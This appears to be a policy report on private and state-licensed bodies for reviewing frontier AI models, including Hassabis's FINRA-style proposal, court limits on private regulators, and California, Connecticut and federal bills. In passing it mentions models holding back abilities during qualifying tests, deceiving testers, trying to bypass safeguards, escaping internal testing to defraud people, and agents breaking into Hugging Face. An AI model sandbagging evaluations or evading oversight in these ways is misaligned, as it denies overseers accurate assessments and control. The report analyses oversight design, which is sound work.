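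The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its files were public. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which should spare most start-ups and universities. The body would revise the benchmarks regularly as models improved.

At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the proposed standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for signs of deception, and for attempts to bypass safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

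The 30 days are a maximum, though Kahn's summary describes them as a minimum. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could comply by sharing a model three days before release. A full 30 days would be just long enough for the 20 business days (four weeks) that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, recommends. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, so a guaranteed month would be a large improvement.

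Hassabis proposes that the body first write its tests in consultation with developers and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would build its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to do well on known questions. It could also hire outside auditors, in which case it would both review models and oversee other reviewers. If the dangers grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

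Hassabis would have the body examine every frontier model, which goes well beyond what FINRA does when it admits a brokerage firm. FINRA assesses whether the firm is fit to sell bonds, but does not examine each bond before the firm sells it. In that respect, his proposal resembles medical device review more than brokerage regulation, and FINRA's record provides little evidence about whether a private body could do such work well or quickly.

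The benchmark threshold could also encourage developers to keep their models just below it. Hassabis thinks companies will want the prestige of being on the frontier, which is plausible while review is voluntary but less so once models must pass it. A developer could hold back a model's abilities during the qualifying tests, and some models might underperform without being instructed to. The body would therefore need to test models that their developers said were not frontier-class.

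The biggest gap is how review would move from voluntary to compulsory. Someone has to decide when the tests are good enough, and a developer that expects to fail has an incentive to say they are not. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear, precise plan for making the system mandatory. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

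### From the Treasury plan to the developers' own body

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, under which an independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to the report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

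The plan had support because the government's improvised holds on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer had annoyed both companies. Wall Street firms were worried about AI's hacking abilities, and the plan would have given them a part in setting the standards too. It was unclear how the government would fund the regulator, what tests it would use, or what the SEC would do.

The SEC is an odd choice of overseer. It protects investors, and if a developer challenged a failed biology test, the commission would have to settle a dispute about virology. Kahn explains the choice by saying that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures trading, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises one for horseracing. The SEC's existing authority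 covers securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before any agency could oversee compulsory review of AI models before release.

The plan then stalled. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李's fuller account of the same reporting by The Information, published on a Chinese financial news site as *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, says that progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

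The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were in talks. Nine days later, The Information reported that they planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

The new body would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Some thought that CAISI, the government's evaluator, lacked the resources to test frontier models fully. The organizers had not yet approached everyone on their list of candidates for scientific adviser, which included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano,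 who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers who have no part in writing the standards. At first, the body is just as likely to be too weak, because without legal power it could do nothing if Meta released a dangerous model without an assessment.

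The body's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues more generally that outside testers can find a model's flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour unless someone requires the company to fix them. Publicity and customer pressure might partly substitute for such a requirement, but they have not stopped any developer from setting its own deadlines for evaluators.

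Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, none of which had become law by late November. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic again called for government-approved tests and audits that could block a deployment, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*. Anthropic, one of the companies planning a body without government oversight, therefore also wants the government to be able to block deployments.

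### Five objections and their remedies

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but think its success depends on choices that Hassabis leaves open. Vinh Nguyen is the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Critics worry first about independence, and compare industry funding of the standards body to issuers paying for their own credit ratings. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a single standards body would not have to compete for clients. But it would depend on very few developers for funding. If five developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget and could leave during the voluntary stage, giving it more power over the body than any brokerage firm has over FINRA.

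One proposed remedy is to split the work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. Developers would pay for testing equipment and software that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organization RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would run the evaluations. This would protect the standards better than rules about board seats do, but neutral funding may be hard to find, since even the audit institute AVERI has donors who work at leading AI companies. Public funding would be more neutral, but it would tie the body to Congress's yearly budget fights.

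Secrecy creates a problem that FINRA has never had. A test that shows how to break into a power grid is itself dangerous, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Intelligence agencies could take control of the body to protect it, but outsiders could then no longer check its work. Without the agencies, the abilities that matter most to national security might go untested. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to tell the body about threats but not write its tests. The body would publish ratings, give developers confidential findings, and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities. Nguyen and colleagues want to settle these levels of secrecy before the first dangerous finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

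They would have each developer commit for several years to both funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally, and the developer could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses the weakness of METR's study of four developers, any of which could have pulled out without the public knowing. It also covers internal deployment, which Hassabis's 30-day period before release would miss.

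Their most fundamental objection is about measurement. Benchmarks become too easy, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. They therefore recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at a single moment, and saying plainly that early evaluations are provisional. This would make the body more like FINRA, which admits firms based on their people and systems. But it conflicts with the last stage of Hassabis's plan, which requires each frontier model to pass a test. A legislature would probably want both kinds of review, and would have to accept that testing the model is less reliable than reviewing the developer.

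Foreign governments and the public may still not trust an American body that industry pays for. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect money for studying effects such as loss of privacy. That might win trust, but a board with more interests to satisfy would take longer to agree on a standard.

### A stock exchange as gatekeeper

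Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organizations under the SEC, and one of them, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, filed proposed AI safety standards with the commission on 1 December 2026. The standards would require an annual independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). In 2019 the exchange proposed a similar rule, which appears in the SEC's *Comments on Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc. (LTSE) Rulemaking*, requiring its listed companies to develop and publish long-term policies.

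The exchange writes the standard but has to file it with the SEC, which can reject it. The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposal to decide and can extend this to up to 240 days, but some rules take effect much sooner. Mondaq's *New Listing Rule Gives Nasdaq Authority To Deny Initial Listings* reports that Nasdaq filed a rule on 12 December 2025 that let it refuse to list companies whose shares seemed vulnerable to manipulation, even if they met every stated requirement. The SEC confirmed a week later that the rule was already in effect.

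A listing standard is a weak gate for AI. It controls access to one exchange, and a developer that dislikes the terms can list its shares on another. Anthropic had already gone public several weeks before the filing. A yearly examination of policies would also miss a model trained and released between examinations. And if each company hired its own examiner, as companies do for financial audits, the examiner would have a reason to be lenient with the client paying it.

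A rule for all public companies would be harder to avoid. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and, at many public companies, an independent auditor to check the assessment. The same approach could apply to controls on AI agents. Investors would have a reason to read the results, since a serious failure could destroy the company's value. But they would care less about harm to other people that the company never has to pay for. The requirement would not cover privately held developers, and some might stay private to avoid a strict rule.

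### How much power a private body may hold

A standards body that can keep a model off the market by refusing to approve it is using government power, and American courts limit how much of that power Congress may give to private parties. A body that only publishes advice needs no special legal authority.

The classic case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Congress had passed a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. The agreement would then bind every other producer. The Supreme Court struck the law down, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate their competitors. Congress then passed a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court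 upheld this law in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the commission was in charge.

Federal appeals courts have accepted FINRA and its predecessor for similar reasons. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and can overturn its penalties. A law that let the three leading developers define a frontier model and block rivals' releases would look much more like the one in Carter Coal.

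Recent disputes about horseracing tested how much control a public agency needs over a private rule-maker. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve rules that were consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the authority's rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

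In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the rule-making part of the law but still struck down the enforcement part, because the private authority decided whom to investigate and punish, and the FTC could step in only afterwards. A few months later the Eighth Circuit upheld the same provisions. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider in light of FCC v. Consumers' Research. In that case it had allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company to estimate the cost of telephone and internet subsidies, because the company only made recommendations and the agency decided.

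Alpine Securities v. FINRA concerned whether FINRA could put a firm out of business by expelling it before the SEC reviewed the decision. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a Utah brokerage, after finding that it had misused customers' money. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA began a faster case that could have expelled the firm before SEC review. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Alpine was likely to win its argument that such an expulsion was unconstitutional. The court let FINRA continue the faster case but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out.

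The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's hearing officers hold their jobs unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The legally safest design for an AI law drafted in 2026 is therefore fairly clear. A private body may test models and propose standards, but a public agency should be able to rewrite the standards, direct their enforcement, and review a severe penalty before it takes effect.

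That would complicate Hassabis's plan to update the tests every quarter. If the agency took 240 days to approve each new benchmark, the body would be ready to propose two more sets before the first was approved. Using the Nasdaq rule as a model, Congress could let new benchmarks take effect when the body files them and give the agency a period in which to suspend them. The agency would still need staff who understood the benchmarks well enough to decide whether to suspend them.

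A body without government oversight avoids these constitutional limits because it exercises no government power. But it may be liable under antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable for ordering its members to cut off an outside broker's telephone connections without giving him a hearing. An agreement by leading developers to slow their work, or to deny a rival a certificate that customers insisted on, could lead to similar lawsuits. Federal oversight would give the companies some protection from such lawsuits, which may be one reason they wanted it.

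### Reviewing a refused release

Suppose Congress let the standards body block a model's release, and it blocked a model called Heron after a 30-day review. The Alpine ruling does not settle whether that decision could take effect immediately, because Alpine was already in business and Heron is not yet on the market. In that respect Heron's developer is more like Larch, which has to stay out of the brokerage business while it appeals.

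The developer would answer that a long delay amounts to a permanent refusal. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about eight weeks later. FINRA's appeals are much slower. If Heron's developer appealed the same day, a hearing could take place as late as 15 May, and the panel could take until 14 July to recommend a decision. The case would reach the SEC only after the private appeal ended, and the SEC has no fixed deadline for deciding such cases. By then Heron might well be obsolete. A private body would in effect have made the final decision, which is what troubled the D.C. Circuit about Alpine's expulsion.

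A law could avoid this by skipping the private appeal. The body would send a proposed refusal straight to the public overseer, which would confirm or reverse it within, say, ten business days. That would add two weeks to a one-month review, but only for models the body wanted to refuse. The deadline may be optimistic, since the FDA recently took about six weeks to decide on files that a private reviewer had already approved. To decide in two weeks, the AI overseer would need its own specialists and its own access to Heron from the day the private review began.

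Hidden tests make a fair appeal harder. FINRA has to tell a rejected firm which standard it failed and why. If the standards body told Heron's developer which questions the model had answered dangerously, the body could not use those questions again. The overseer's staff could examine the questions in private and describe the failure to the developer, but a developer facing a loss of billions of dollars would probably ask a court for more detail.

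Withdrawing a model after release would resemble Alpine's case more closely. Suppose the body approved Heron and learned in June that users could bypass its biological safeguards. If the body had to wait for public review before suspending the model, people could keep using it. Congress would do better to give the agency itself emergency power to suspend a model the same day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, and let the developer contest the order afterwards.

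These cases all protect the company that a private body regulates. They would let Heron's developer challenge a refusal, but nobody would have a similar right to challenge an approval. A law that did only what the courts require would therefore provide a check on wrongful refusals but not on mistaken approvals. To catch mistaken approvals, Congress would also have to order and fund new reviews of models the body had already approved.

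## Licensed private regulators and the state laws built on the idea

A monopoly like FINRA's keeps companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, but it gives the reviewer little reason to improve. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators that compete for clients, and require AI companies to buy their services. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Virginia passed laws that draw on similar ideas. None of these laws requires a developer to hire a reviewer or to get a reviewer's approval before releasing a model.

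### Competition between regulators

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods can achieve those outcomes. It then writes detailed rules for its clients, checks whether they comply and penalizes those that do not. It would have much more freedom than an American certifier of radio equipment, because the FCC sets the emission limits for devices.

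*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) quotes Hadfield and Clark's account of how private regulators would compete. Each company would have to choose a regulator but could switch, and it would compare regulators on cost and efficiency. Regulators would therefore have a reason to invent better methods, including ones that use AI. Suppose one regulator, Alder, takes four weeks to test a model's safeguards, and another, Birch, builds software that finds the same faults in one week. Developers would move to Birch and Alder would have to catch up, whereas a public agency without rivals could go on taking four weeks.

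But developers would be just as pleased if Birch saved three weeks by missing half the faults. Only the government would have reason to object, so the scheme depends on whether officials can tell the two cases apart. If they can't, competition is likely to reward leniency, as it did among rating agencies and car inspectors.

Regulatory markets are well suited to self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to count, but poorly suited to frontier models. Suppose a careless regulator reviews five frontier models in three years and has a 10 percent chance of giving a false pass in each review. It would have a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of a perfect record. Even if it did approve a dangerous model, the harm might take years to appear. The government could repeat some of the reviews instead of waiting for disasters, but that would take expertise, and the scarcity of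 that expertise is one of the main arguments for private regulators.

### Paying regulators for vigilance

In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han study how to reward the regulators. They use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. They warn against "bounty incentives", which pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, because AI companies can learn how closely each regulator checks and adjust their behaviour to match.

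A bounty for catching unsafe models can reward careless regulators, as an example with invented numbers shows. A careful regulator spends $2 million more on each review than a careless one, and the government pays $10 million for every unsafe model a regulator catches. Developers know that the careful regulator would catch their unsafe models, so they bring it only safe ones and take the unsafe ones to the careless regulator. The careful regulator never earns a bounty and loses $2 million a review. If the careless regulator catches one in five unsafe models, it earns an average of $2 million a review.

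Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. In the example, the careful regulator would receive $10 million a review and keep $8 million after its extra costs. The careless one, which misses four unsafe models in five, would receive the same $10 million unless the government discovered a miss. Being careful therefore pays better once the government discovers more than a quarter of the misses.

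This result is theoretical, and real regulators and developers may not behave as the model assumes. But the assumption that developers can judge how thorough a reviewer is seems realistic for frontier AI, where people in the field know one another. The result also strengthens the case for back-checks, because a government that cannot find a regulator's mistakes cannot use vigilant incentives, however generous the fee. The government also needs some control over the money, because if developers pay regulators directly, it has no fee to withhold and must rely on fines or revoking licences.

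### Legal protection as an inducement

Dean Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom and the Mercatus Center when he published his framework in 2025, names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his main inspirations. But he makes the scheme voluntary. Developers would join to get a safe harbor from tort law, the body of law that lets injured people sue for compensation. Ball sets out these steps:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
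2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. A developer can apply to any of them for certification, and the body audits it once a year.
3. While it is certified, the developer is not liable in tort when other people misuse its models to cause harm.
4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws its certificate for non-compliance.
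5. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licences. It can revoke the licence of a negligent one.

Ball proposes certifying companies rather than individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. The commission would not have broad power to make rules. He wants the private bodies to try different methods and perhaps specialize in different kinds of model.

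Ball defends the safe harbor by comparing AI to other technologies that the whole economy uses. If a criminal commits fraud by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks it would be equally unreasonable to make AI developers pay for whatever their customers do with a general-purpose technology. He also doubts that lawsuits would produce good safety standards, since judges and juries lack expertise and most cases are settled or dismissed before trial. He says only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims.

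The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while a phone company has no similar control over what its callers say. Ball would still hold developers liable for harm they cause through their own use of a model. His example is a model that escapes from internal testing and defrauds people. A safe harbor of this kind would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

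Ball relies mainly on the threat of revoking a private body's licence to prevent a race to the bottom. If a developer used the most lenient body and one of the developer's models caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the body's licence, and all the body's clients would lose their safe harbor. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients.

Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If one body certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. The commission might hesitate to do that, especially if no other body had enough staff to oversee them. The threat of revocation would also do little about false passes that nobody had discovered.

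Ball suggests other protections against capture. A law could make reviewers' staff sell their investments in AI companies, limit how many staff come from the industry, and keep people who recently worked in it off reviewers' boards. It could also weaken the safe harbor, for example by ending it for incidents that cause more than $500 million of damage. Another option is a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the person suing shows otherwise. Ball expects some developers would not join the scheme for this weaker protection.

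Any safe harbor attracts developers by reducing the compensation available to people they injure. A developer that expects to pay little in damages has little reason to join, while one that expects to pay a lot has a strong reason to join, but its victims would lose a lot of compensation. A developer that would fail certification can also release its model without it, so the scheme could improve the behaviour of companies that want certification but would not stop a reckless one.

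### SB 813 and the retreat from immunity

California came close to testing a much stronger inducement than Ball's. SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep records, according to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan for private certification of AI. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group promoting it.

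Under the new text, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organization would write a plan for judging whether a developer had taken enough care. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not change it. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a defence against every claim except intentional misconduct.

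SB 813's immunity went further than Ball's. Ball would protect developers from claims over misuse by others, while SB 813 covered any injury or property damage the model caused. The bill protected companies that used a certified model as well as its developer. It also covered recklessness and gross negligence, which Ball excludes.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objects strongly to the immunity. It gives the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. A company would also have a reason not to investigate a certified product, because ignorance would protect it from a charge of intentional misconduct.

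The analysts also expected private certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients, and doubted that the Attorney General could monitor them. The certifiers would audit their own independence, and the only penalty for misconduct was losing their designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. A developer with a meaningful certificate could therefore use it in its defence without any new immunity.

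The analysts had the stronger argument about this bill, though Ball would answer that the uncertainty of those court cases is the problem. The immunity would have lasted as long as a model was certified, even if the developer discovered new dangers in the meantime. McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which would protect only developers, and to add conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers.

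The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. When McNerney revived it in January 2026, he dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a new AI standards and safety commission. Later versions required the commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. On 24 August, he removed the commission and its standards and gave a smaller set of duties to the existing Government Operations Agency.

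Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179, although some commentary from that August wrongly says the bill had failed. On 5 August, the Assembly's appropriations committee put it on the "suspense file", where expensive bills wait and many fail. The committee approved an amended version eight days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against.

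### What California's agency must do

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls the private reviewers independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what an IVO has to include in its application, how to judge it, and when to suspend or remove it. The agency has to consider at least four things about each applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures of them
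- whether it has enough technical experts
- how it handles conflicts of interest
- whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses

The agency must publish its criteria and keep them up to date. It must also convene working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Its procedures for removing an IVO must consider poor cybersecurity, which is sensible given the theft of METR's credits.

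The law sets no date for approving the first IVO and does not tell the agency to decide how safe a model must be. California has therefore kept the licensing part of a regulatory market but left out the required outcomes and the obligation for developers to use a licensed regulator.

A developer that wants a review can choose its IVO and pay it at market rates. The payment cannot depend on the result, which rules out the success fees that undercover reporters found among European device certifiers. An IVO may still worry about its next contract. The agency can remove a bad IVO but has no power under the law to change a particular assessment.

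Unless the agency asks for more information, California will also be unable to measure its reviewers' speed or consistency, or to identify models they wrongly passed. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its funding, governance and application. The report does not have to include how many models the IVO assessed, how long the work took or what it found.

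The remaining inducement is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may not add much, since courts can already consider such evidence, as the Consumer Attorneys argued about the earlier bill. A developer might still want a state-approved reviewer's report to reassure its customers.

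The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is easier than IVO designation is meant to be, because an auditor mainly has to disclose its qualifications and methods. The law does not require anyone to commission an audit.

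It does give registered auditors more detailed duties than SB 813 gives IVOs. They may not audit their own work or take a job with the client during the audit. Nobody may audit a subject they had material responsibility for as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. The auditor's report must list any important gaps in the information or access it received, so a reviewer given only a few days with a model would have to disclose what it had missed. But the report goes to the client, not the state. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and the agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

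The final version guards against one conflict of interest less strictly than earlier versions, which barred an auditor from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The law now allows the auditor to start negotiating for a job as soon as its part in the audit ends. Because there are so few frontier developers, an auditor who hopes to work for one would have an obvious reason not to offend it.

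Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford much more easily than a small nonprofit evaluator.

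### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. Connecticut's legislature had already passed a pilot programme that spring, and Connecticut may approve reviewers before California finishes writing its criteria.

The pilot first appeared in SB 5, a broad AI bill. The state's consumer protection commissioner could approve up to five IVOs between July 2027 and June 2030, according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* calls it a four-year project, but those dates span three years. HB 5222, another act from the same session, also requires the department to run an independent verification pilot, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative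 Session Summary* (2026), though the details of the two pilots may differ.

Under Connecticut's SB 5, each IVO proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The commissioner then signs an agreement with the IVO that fixes the harms it covers and the minimum standards for its audits. SB 5 is closer to a regulatory market than California's law because it requires measurable targets. But Hadfield and Clark want the government to choose the outcomes, while in Connecticut the IVO makes the first proposal. Two IVOs could apply different limits to the same risk, so a model might pass with one and fail with the other even if neither made a mistake.

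The pilot would give the state better evidence than California is likely to get. IVOs must share data with the attorney general and report every year. They must also have a procedure for reassessing a verified model after its developer makes an important change. The commissioner can remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. Requiring a serious weakness is fairer than punishing a reviewer for every accident, but someone has to work out why the review failed.

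The legal benefit for developers is narrow. They could use a verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the IVO had approval to check for that harm. They could not use it if they had misled the IVO, behaved recklessly or ignored a correction it required. A verification would give them no defence against enforcement by the attorney general or a state agency. Connecticut offers developers much less than Ball would. This protects injured people but may leave the pilot with too few volunteers.

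The consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and the legislature should receive the results by 31 January 2029. The department must assess how well the pilot worked and compare it with similar efforts in other states. It may also report how many companies took part and whether the pilot met its targets. The department will have at most 18 months of data, so the evaluation will probably show more about how long reviews take and whether developers want them than about whether they prevent serious harm.

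Virginia has so far committed only to a study, and would need another law before it could license IVOs. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* required that commission to consider whether IVOs would be feasible and how much they would cost the state. The commission also had to examine whether good measures of AI risk exist, a question that California's law leaves to its agency and its reviewers. If the commission favoured the idea, it then had to assess whether a state agency could license IVOs. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

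| Measure | What the state must do | Date | Effect of a review in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Write rules for approving and removing IVOs | By 1 January 2028 | Relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | Open a registry of auditors | By 1 January 2029 | No special effect |
| Connecticut pilot (SB 5 version) | Run a trial with up to five IVOs | From 1 July 2027 | Usable in some private lawsuits |
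| Virginia study | Consider whether to license IVOs | Report due 1 November 2026 | None |

### Reviewers before requirements

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep up with AI and that the public cannot trust companies to assess themselves. It proposes that the state set safety outcomes and that licensed organizations compete to verify that they are met. Companies would join voluntarily in return for public trust and legal clarity. Separate bodies would build the AI, test it and set the standard.

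Fathom, a nonprofit, says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but it had something to gain from SB 813. In 2025 it told the Senate's analysts that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers. That is a good reason for the agency to be careful about whose advice it takes on the criteria, though it does not make Fathom's argument wrong.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bill even after the August changes. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from the day before the final amendments, BSA argues that California should decide which uses of AI need outside review before it creates a class of approved reviewers. It also complains that the bill did not require an IVO to have experience of similar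 work, accreditation under a recognized scheme or independently tested methods. An official designation could then make an incompetent reviewer seem credible.

BSA would prefer California to rely on international standards and to require companies to assess the impact and manage the risks of their own high-risk systems. Common standards would help a developer that sells the same model everywhere. But companies would still be assessing themselves, which Fathom objects to.

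BSA is also worried that a voluntary audit could become compulsory in practice. If courts treat an audit as relevant evidence, a company without one may look careless, so lawyers will advise their clients to buy one. In its letter, BSA asked the legislature to state that skipping an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted law grants only part of this request, by providing that failure to meet one of its standards does not alone create liability. Pressure to get an audit might lead more companies to hire reviewers, but it could just as easily create demand for the cheapest audit that would satisfy a court.

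BSA's complaint about qualifications is persuasive, and the agency could address it by requiring a record of competent work. BSA's argument about timing is weaker. Europe's queue for medical device certificates shows what can happen when a law requires reviews before there are enough reviewers, and California has at least started with the reviewers. But reviewers need clients to gain experience, and a voluntary scheme with little legal benefit may not attract them.

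Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected audit requirements to follow California's two laws, and she called 2027 "the year of the AI audit". The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed reviewers. If Congress passed it, that requirement could come before California had approved any IVO.

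## The FRONTIER Act: federally licensed reviewers for the largest developers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire an approved reviewer, which California's SB 813 leaves optional. Six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Like SB 813, the bill calls its reviewers IVOs. An IVO would judge whether a developer controls catastrophic risks well enough, but could not approve or block a model.

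### From discussion draft to bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on 4 June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. CAISI, the government's AI evaluator, would have licensed the IVOs.

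The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which drew opposition from both parties. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal displacement of state laws a "non-starter". Lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, 203 of them in all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

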